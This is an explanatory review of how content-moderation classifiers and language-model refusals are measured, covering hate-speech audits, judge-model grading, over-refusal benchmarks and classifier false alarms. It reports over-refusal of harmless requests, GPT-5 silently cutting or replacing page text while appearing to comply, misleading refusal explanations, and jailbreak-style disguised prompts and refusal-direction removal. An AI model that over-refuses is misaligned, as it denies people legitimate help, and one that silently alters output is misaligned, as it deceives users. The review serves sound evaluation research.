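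Recall varied sharply with the rule. On a set of comments from news sites, Gemini caught 91% of texts that broke the wording rule but only 25% of those that broke the intention rule. The models also had trouble giving different verdicts on the same text under different rules. For example, a question about how to commit a murder and escape punishment expresses a harmful intention but gives no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both the intention and instruction rules. When these two rules required different verdicts on text from a set of real chatbot conversations, the four models got both right only 6% to 17% of the time.

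This is a problem for any service that relies on written policies, because the model may keep flagging content that seems harmful in general even after staff narrow a rule.

Irrelevant details of a prompt can change which kind of error a model makes. Hu asked models to answer "A" to flag a text and "B" to pass it, then swapped the letters. In four of twelve comparisons, the swap changed whether a model's errors were mainly false alarms or misses. On the texts about everyday morality, it cut the share of immoral actions OLMo missed from about 80% to 2%, but raised its false-alarm rate from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions changed the main type of error in only one of the twelve comparisons.

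### A live system: Bluesky

Most moderation systems are hard to check from outside, but Bluesky publishes its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) used these labels to measure precision and recall on real posts from 2025. Bluesky applies some labels automatically, mainly to sexual or graphic images, and relies more on staff for labels such as "rude" and "threat".

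To measure precision, the researchers reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. The sample had about the same number of posts for each of nine labels, but most of the labels Bluesky applies are for explicit sexual images, and the researchers agreed with all of those in the sample. Weighting each label's result by how often Bluesky used it would give a precision of about 95%.

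The "rude" label had the lowest precision, at 50.9%. Nearly all the posts with this label were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation, so Bluesky's moderators may have had good reasons for the label that weren't visible in the reply itself.

To measure recall, the researchers reviewed 1,000 random posts and judged 27 to be unsafe. Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 22%. Because the sample contained so few unsafe posts, the true figure could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%. Bluesky caught 6 of the 10 posts that belonged under its mostly automatic labels and none of the 17 that belonged under labels applied mainly by staff. Singh and colleagues explain that moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or the system has flagged.

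The researchers also looked at why the automatic system missed unsafe images. They ran 336 unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones through a published version of Bluesky's rules, and found 36 unsafe images that both Bluesky and these rules had missed. In 22 cases, the underlying image classifier had given a fairly high score that was still below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it had given a high score for a visual feature that none of Bluesky's rules used. Bluesky could therefore have caught all 36 by changing its rules, although lower thresholds would also have flagged more harmless images.

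### How do researchers grade refusals?

To test refusals, researchers send a model harmful requests and measure its compliance rate, the share of requests it answers. Searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't help" is unreliable because a model may apologise and then give the instructions, or give only some of them. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and classifies the reply using written criteria.

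*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which covers more than 7 million replies, used two judges from different model families. A judge from the same family as the tested model might apply the same standards for what is safe and miss the same mistakes.

Judges are good at deciding whether a model complied at all. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, a judge matched the human verdict on 95 of 100 replies. Judges are less reliable at rating how much help a reply gives. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, sorts replies into five groups, from full compliance to direct refusal. Its judge found 94% of the replies that people considered full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. A test that used this judge to count full compliance would make models look more dangerous than they are. People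 didn't agree much with each other about what counted as full compliance either.

Agreement between graders also depends on the type of request. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with research misconduct, human graders agreed least with each other and with the judges on requests that disguised their purpose.

Grading errors on individual replies don't always change the overall result. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), a paper on a new safeguard, repeated its grading with three other judges. They agreed with the original judge on 85% to 91% of replies to harmful requests, but the measured compliance rate changed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

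Compliance rates also depend on how hard the testers try. The US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by asking for help with attacks. *Artificial Intelligence*, its October 2026 report on the tests, found that the requests triggered safeguards on all four systems, but each later gave usable information. The tests show that determined people can get past each system's safeguards, but they don't measure how often those people succeed.

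### Which figures can be compared?

OpenAI's AUPRC of 0.637 for threats, ShieldGemma's miss rate of 50.2% and Bluesky's recall of 0.222 are not comparable, because they are different measures taken on different texts under different policies. Comparisons are much safer when every system judges the same texts against the same labels. For instance, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) compares guard models on one shared set of prompts. Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 on that set (71.5%) than the older Llama Guard 3 (77.2%), though the newer model might do better on prompts that fit its own taxonomy more closely.

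Even on the same texts, equal F1 can conceal a large practical difference. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, on a test that Reflection built:

| Model | F1 on users' requests | Harmful requests caught with at most 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% |

DeepSeek's scores tend to be close to 0 or 1 for both harmless and harmful texts, so raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms also discards many correct flags. Reflection's classifier had an advantage on the company's own test, so the ranking may not hold on other tests. But comparing systems at the same false-alarm rate is fairer for a team that can review only a limited number of messages.

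Small differences between systems' scores may mean little. Ovalle and colleagues found that many models now exceed 95% F1 on several public benchmarks, which leaves little room to tell good classifiers apart. Verdicts can also vary between runs. When Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 test cases to the same version of Tuteliq three times, 3.2% of them got a different decision in at least one run. Updates add further variation, as they did to Perspective's scores.

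Comparing the risks from different harms requires knowing how often people make each kind of request, as well as how often the model refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a model's requests are for sexual content and 0.1% are for violent extremism, and that it refuses 99% of each. Out of a million requests, it would answer 500 for sexual content and 10 for violent extremism. Using real data, the paper found that models with similar refusal rates for sexual and violent content would expose users to sexual content at least ten times as often as to violent content.

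## Why do classifiers flag harmless speech about minorities and pass coded hatred?

A classifier that relies mainly on individual words could flag a harmless post on a neighbourhood forum, such as "My gay neighbours have painted their garage," because "gay" appears in many hateful posts. It could also pass "Ever since those people moved in, I lock my garage twice." That post may be an attack on a family's race or religion, but it contains no slur or threat, names no group, and uses words like "lock" and "garage" that don't appear in many hateful posts.

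The second post is an example of implicit hate speech, which demeans a group through stereotype, irony or code, without slurs. Tests of commercial services show that they flag harmless speech about minorities and also miss implicit hate, in large part because they rely on surface wording.

### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective API. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. In this black-box audit, they could see the scores but not the models that produced them.

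They first compared the services' decisions with the labels in four public English datasets. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, and SBIC, which contains real posts, focus on implicit hate and stereotypes. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. Civil Comments, which contains long comments, and HateXplain, which contains short posts, have more explicit abuse. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate.

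| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 5.6% / about 54% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% |
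| Perspective API | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |

The paper reports that OpenAI's service missed 33.2% of the hateful text in ToxiGen, which conflicts with its other figures. Half of the dataset is hateful, so an accuracy of 70.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in the two datasets of implicit hate speech than in either dataset of explicit hate speech. False alarms were most common on HateXplain, where all five services flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts. Google's low miss rates are weak evidence of accuracy because its service flagged a large share of all texts, including harmless ones.

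Some of the misses come from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but its AUROC there was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught more. Measured accuracy also depends on the test. Jigsaw reports an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. In the audit, it scored 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published, but 0.70 on HateXplain.

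The researchers also calculated AUROC for eight groups. For each group, they mixed texts about that group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. These are the results on ToxiGen, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black people | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
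| Disabled people | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latino people | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Across the datasets, the services tended to flag harmless speech about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and to miss hatred against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

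### Which words cause the errors?

Texts about one group may be harder to judge than texts about another, so these results don't show that identity words cause the false alarms. To test whether they do, the researchers changed only the identity word in each sentence. They paired each of 34 terms for minority groups with a term for the corresponding majority.

For example, "Being Muslim is fun" got an average score of 0.42 across the five services, while "Being Christian is fun" got 0.36. The sentence about a minority can also score lower, as with "Being Latinx is fun" (0.24) and "Being White is fun" (0.33).

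The full test used 25,738 pairs built from simple templates and 9,190 pairs based on real HateXplain posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every sample and on every service. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score.

Training data may explain both effects. In the HateXplain posts used for this test, 85% of those containing one of the minority terms were hateful, as were 97% of those containing terms related to Muslims. A classifier trained on similar posts could learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of hate. Only 45 of the pairs involved Latino people, compared with 4,140 for Muslims. With so few examples, a classifier would have little chance to learn to recognize hatred against Latino people.

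To find which words drove particular errors, the researchers used Shapley values. This method hides different combinations of words, records how the score changes, and averages each word's contribution. Suppose a classifier reads "gay neighbours" and gives these invented scores:

- With both words hidden, the score is 0.1.
- With only "gay" visible, it is 0.5.
- With only "neighbours" visible, it is 0.1.
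- With both visible, it is 0.6.

"Gay" adds 0.4 by itself and 0.5 when "neighbours" is already visible, an average of 0.45. "Neighbours" adds nothing by itself and 0.1 when "gay" is already visible, an average of 0.05. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 0.5, and nearly all of it comes from "gay".

In the audit, words such as "gay", "muslim" and "chinese" pushed OpenAI's service towards false alarms on ToxiGen. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false alarms, 26 named an identity. In hateful sentences that the services missed, pleasant or neutral words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores.

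Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and recorded a likely reason for each. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the reasons for misses, depending on the service. Hateful comments that resembled neutral description made up another 15% to 22%, and unfamiliar or indirect names for the target group made up 8% to 15%. Deliberate misspellings, a well-known way to get past filters, accounted for at most 3%. Most of the missed texts therefore lacked familiar warning words.

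Common causes of false alarms were neutral mentions of a group, descriptions of hateful events, and slurs or swearing used without hatred. The services also flagged counter-speech, in which people argue against hatred and often quote it. The researchers thought some of the original labels were wrong, so the measured error rates include some mistakes in the datasets.

Reactions to identity words do not explain all of these errors. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in the word-swapping test but still missed more than half of the implicit hate in both datasets. Reducing a model's reaction to identity words, as OpenAI's synthetic training sentences were meant to do, can prevent false alarms without teaching the model to recognise a hateful implication. Google's service raised many false alarms on texts about Muslims, but the identity terms themselves had little effect in the word-swapping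 test, so other words in those texts may be responsible.

### Do newer systems make the same errors?

At least three of the five services have since changed or are about to close. OpenAI introduced omni-moderation in September 2024, soon after the audit ended, and Perspective closes at the end of 2026. According to Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation*, the company deprecated the tested service in February 2024 and will retire it in early 2027. The old service had a built-in list of terms, but its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has none and relies on language and vision models, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

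A model that doesn't use a word list can still react too strongly to particular words. Reclaimed slurs are a good test of this because a word that outsiders use as an insult may express affection or pride when members of the group use it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word or the b-word).

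At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post, and the majority label served as the reference. The labellers were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, so the labels show how community members read the post under that assumption, which may differ from what the author meant.

Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. Across all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the n-word, nearly all scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and most of the systems did no better.

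Omni-moderation made both kinds of error. It gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores close to zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, although its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The test also put the general-purpose models at a disadvantage, because the basic prompt left out an assumption the human labellers made, that the author was a member of the community.

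The same kind of error can affect what a language model learns, because developers often use filters to remove undesirable text before training. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four such filters with three guard models on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The figures below cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

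| System | Mentions of cisgender people flagged | Mentions of transgender people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three guard models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Their verdicts agreed more closely with the blocklist of sexual words than with the other filters, which fits the idea that they react to vocabulary. But these results are weaker evidence of bias than the word swaps because they compare different sentences. For example, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but 99.3% of those sentences contained a word on the sexual blocklist, and many may have come from adult websites.

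Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged. This percentage may not hold for flags in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two annotators can't represent the range of people's views about harm.

### Ordinary rudeness limits automation

Hateful posts are rare on real platforms, while insults and swearing are common. A classifier that reacts to aggressive words will therefore flag far more rude posts than hateful ones.

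*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested hate speech classifiers on tweets in eight languages. Native speakers trained for the task labelled 540,000 tweets, drawn from nearly all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful. The researchers then ranked the tweets using the best available classifier for each language. Among the top 0.5% by hate score, 38% were offensive but not hateful, meaning they used aggressive or profane language without attacking a protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hateful remarks in order to discuss them.

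No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which caught many hateful tweets but flagged a great many that were not hateful.

The ranking was still useful, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. For every 100,000 tweets, reviewers could read the 3,200 highest-scoring ones and delete only the hateful ones, which would be about 145 of the 290 in total. Deleting all 3,200 automatically would also remove more than 3,000 tweets that weren't hateful.

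Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, in which reviewers gave priority to tweets that were also getting a lot of engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, it would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is how much platforms spend on reviewers, not what the technology can do. Their simulation assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, which may be difficult in practice.

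### When every part is harmless

Some harmful material contains no suspicious part. For example, a video might show migrants leaving a boat and then cut to rats leaving a ship. Together the clips compare people to vermin, but each is harmless by itself, so a check of individual frames would find nothing wrong. Microsoft describes a similar problem with memes in *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, noting that separate checks of images and text can miss objectionable combinations of the two.

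Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied videos of this kind in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. They generated 9,725 videos with AI and collected a separate, smaller set of real ones from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. The harm came from a sequence of images in 128 of the real videos and from the combination of images and sound in another 50. The researchers added 122 harmless videos on related topics.

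In a study with 20 participants, viewers who saw whole videos judged 93.75% of the harmful real ones to be harmful, while viewers who saw only the separate parts gave that answer 6.25% of the time.

AI models did much worse. The researchers tested them with a general moderation prompt, then with a written policy that defined the categories of harm.

| Model | Harmful videos caught: no policy | Harmful videos caught: with policy | Harmless videos passed: no policy | Harmless videos passed: with policy |
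|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Image sequences* | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.8% | 35.2% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 18.8% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.2% | 16.4% | 99.2% | 100% |
| *Images with sound* | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0% | 36.0% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 24.0% | 30.0% | 98.4% | 97.5% |

The gap between people and models is probably somewhat smaller than in these figures, because a model got credit for a harmful video only if its explanation was also right, while the human viewers only had to answer yes or no. Even so, a platform that relied on GPT-5.4's verdicts would have had almost no false alarms on this test but let most of the harmful videos through.

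### Does more context or a written policy help?

If a classifier makes mistakes because it relies on surface features, explaining the rule or showing it more context might help, but the results are mixed.

Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slur use to the prompt and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 then agreed with the community labels more often, but Llama 3 and another open model, WildLlama, did worse. All of them, including the two whose verdicts got worse, began to repeat the definitions' wording in their explanations, whichever verdict they reached. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in the models' explanations for calling uses of the n-word derogatory.

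A policy change can reduce one kind of error while increasing another, as it did with ShieldGemma. When the researchers added a line saying that reclaimed language was allowed, the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became less likely to silence members of a community but more likely to miss real abuse, and a developer who looked only at the F1 score would see just the improvement.

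A definition also can't supply facts missing from the text. The same sentence may be friendly from one author and hostile from another, and a service that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which information about the author or the surrounding discussion improved hate speech detection. To use information about authors, a platform would have to collect or guess details of their identities, which carries its own risks.

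In the video study, the models already had the information they needed. Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, and sharper images didn't help beyond a moderate resolution. The written policy helped more on the AI-generated videos than on the real image sequences. For example, it raised Gemini's detection rate from 17.9% to 44.3% on generated image sequences and from 32.8% to 35.2% on real ones. Telling models to identify the parts, compare them and then judge the whole also helped, but most of the gap remained.

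Training made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5 on AI-generated videos paired with written explanations of how the parts combined to cause harm. Detection rose by more than 60 percentage points in the strongest versions, without more false alarms on harmless videos. It also rose sharply on the real videos, which suggests that the models learned more than the quirks of AI-generated footage. The experiment covered only video, so it doesn't show whether similar training would help a text classifier detect the hostility in "those people".

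## When do models refuse harmless requests?

Like classifiers, models can react to alarming words. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a frozen program, but a model might refuse because the word "kill" also appears in questions about killing a person. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

### How do researchers test for over-refusal?

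Researchers usually test for unnecessary refusals with harmless prompts that look dangerous, often paired with similarly worded harmful ones. If both prompts in a pair contain "kill", a model that refuses every prompt containing that word gets only one right, and so does a model that never refuses. To get both right, a model has to distinguish the two meanings.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes two widely used tests of whether models refuse harmless requests. XSTest (2024) contains contrasting safe and unsafe prompts. OR-Bench (2025) has 80,000 machine-written prompts, enough to compare models on a large scale.

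Anthropic runs a test of its own, with harmless and harmful requests in seven languages and sixteen policy areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, gives these results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused: model alone | Harmless requests refused: on claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely: model alone | Harmful requests handled safely: on claude.ai |
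|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation on claude.ai, its chat site. These instructions made all four models safer on harmful requests but also made them refuse more harmless ones. If Fable 5.1 received a million requests on sensitive subjects and 1,000 of them were harmful (an invented share), the instructions would prevent about 49 unsafe answers and cause about 3,400 needless refusals.

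All these rates are low, but Anthropic chose the requests itself and tested the models without the classifiers used in its finished products. Results also vary by subject. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused harmless ones more often.

### Why does a safety test need harmless requests?

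Many safety tests send only harmful requests and report how many the model refuses. Consider three imaginary models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Distinguishes well | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

As with classifiers, a test with only harmful examples would give the first model a perfect score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference in the last column the harm gap. The gap shows whether refusals depend on harm, but it has to be reported with the two rates, because the first and third models have the same gap but different rates.

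The problem is especially serious in tests of disguised requests. One common disguise replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Researchers usually disguise only harmful requests, because they want to know whether the disguise stops a model from refusing. Zhang and colleagues also disguised harmless requests on matching themes. They tested four small open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

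| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Disguised: harmful refused | Disguised: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmless and harmful requests equally often, so it looks like the safest of the four models only when judged on disguised harmful requests alone. Mistral's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, but it also refused 63% of the harmless ones.

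These tests place the disguised text in a template that describes it as encoded and asks the model to work with it. On two of the four models, this template, rather than the unusual letters, was the main cause of the lost harm gap. The researchers found this by putting ordinary text in the same template.

Scoring a model only on harmful requests can also hide progress. The researchers followed one model through three stages of a published training process. Its harm gap on disguised requests rose from 20 to 46 percentage points, while its refusal rate on the harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to be statistically clear. That refusal rate alone would suggest that the training did nothing or made the model slightly less safe.

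Some disguises confuse models more than others. When requests were written in bold mathematical letters instead of lookalikes, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. Refusing all disguised text may be a reasonable policy, since few honest users send it. The paper takes no position on that policy, but argues that a safety score should at least reveal when a model is following it.

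### Why doesn't one correction work for every task?

Researchers can weaken refusals by removing a direction from a model's activations. Maskey and colleagues tested whether the same method could cure over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model ordinary tasks on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about making chlorine gas. The model sometimes refused, although neither task helps anyone kill a person or make the gas.

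The researchers calculated two directions from the model's average activations:

- *r* = average for refused harmful requests − average for answered harmless requests
- *v* = average for refused harmless requests − average for answered harmless requests

To remove the first direction from a list of activations *h*, they scaled *r* to length 1 and subtracted the part of *h* that lies along it:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

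For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), removing the part of *h* along *r* leaves (0, 4).

Removing *r*, the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, cut those refusals from 68% to 20%, so this one direction accounted for most of them, whatever the task. Removing it had less effect on over-refusal, which means the correction reduces the refusals developers want to keep more than the ones they want to eliminate. Over-refusal is less affected because its direction, *v*, only partly overlaps with *r*. Their cosine similarity was 0.41 at one of the later layers. If over-refusal moves the activations one unit along *v*, removing *r* still leaves about 0.91 of a unit, since √(1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.91.

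The model's activations formed clusters by task. A harmless translation request that the model refused was close to the translation requests it answered, not to the harmful requests it refused. The small shift in activations that led to a refusal pointed in a different direction for each task, so averaging these shifts gives a direction that fits none of the tasks well.

When the researchers used a separate correction for each task, over-refusal disappeared and the model kept more of its refusals of harmful requests. This method requires knowing which task the user has set. A simple classifier could identify the task with 99% accuracy by the model's sixth layer, but probably because all the prompts for a task used similar instructions, whereas real requests are more varied. The study covers only one small model, and all its over-refusals involved a task applied to a supplied text, so the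 pattern may not hold for questions like the programmer's. Safe-completion training discourages needless refusals without such corrections.

### Refusals that change without notice

A provider can change what its model refuses at any time, and outsiders will see the change only if they keep repeating the same test. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to do this. Of its 421 topics, 401 come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and the other 20 are subjects that China censors heavily online. For these topics, the researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages, which should rarely give a model reason to refuse. They used the same version of each page throughout so that edits to Wikipedia couldn't affect the results.

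Every two weeks, the system sends each model the pages with "repeat after me:" before the text, then searches the replies for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat". It sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-5 1.2%. The endpoint flagged 2.4%, mostly for violence. One flagged page described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

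Refusal rates vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that China censors, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

The researchers also found two changes that OpenAI had not announced:

- **Israel.** Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusals did not increase.
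- **Abortion.** In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20%, and GPT-4.1 reached 30% soon afterwards. GPT-5 objected to "potentially dangerous procedural details" in Wikipedia's text.

These percentages come from only about ten pages per topic, and GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two. To check whether chance could explain the change, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. The refusals were therefore probably not due to chance, but a single attempt can miss a page that the model usually refuses.

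The reason for the change is less clear. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but the researchers can only speculate about a connection.

A model's own explanation for a refusal is also an unreliable guide to its cause. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals, but it often repeated longer pages than the ones it refused. GPT-5 declined to repeat the page "Tech bro" because it couldn't verify recent claims about real people, yet it repeated many other pages with similar claims, so a refusal that mentions unverified claims is weak evidence that the model checked anything.

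GPT-5's lower rate also calls for some caution, because models sometimes cut or replaced parts of a page while appearing to comply, and the refusal rate doesn't count these replies. Dai and colleagues consider them deceptive, because a user may not notice that anything is missing.

### Claude Fable 5's false alarms

A product can block many harmless requests even if its underlying model rarely refuses them. After Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, sent it 120 multiple-choice exam questions from a public set.

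| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 without classifiers, it refused only 0.01% of harmless requests, so the classifiers almost certainly caused these blocks.

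Fable 5 blocked 36% of the questions overall, but half of all the questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, so the rate for ordinary users would be much lower. Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions includes correct detections, so it isn't a false-alarm rate, though a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took it for one. The practitioner also reported that common terms in defensive security work, such as CVEs (catalogue entries for known software flaws), frequently caused a switch to Opus 4.8.

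Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because beneficial and dangerous research can involve the same steps. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

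In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut how often biology requests were switched to a weaker model by about 85%. If the update removed only unnecessary flags, at most about 15% of the earlier flags were on requests that Anthropic still wanted to block. The new classifier allows everyday health and school questions but still blocks much professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

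False alarms on cybersecurity requests initially increased. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for all users and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique did little to hinder attackers while interrupting programmers more often.

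Fable 5.1 reduced the problem in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The new safeguards let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Anthropic also found that the new classifiers blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

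Another safeguard drew complaints because it affected some work on developing advanced language models without informing the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic could fairly use the visible filters, despite their sensitivity, but considered the hidden one more damaging. Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to an Opus model. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". People can test and evade a visible safeguard more easily, so it has to flag more requests to be equally effective.

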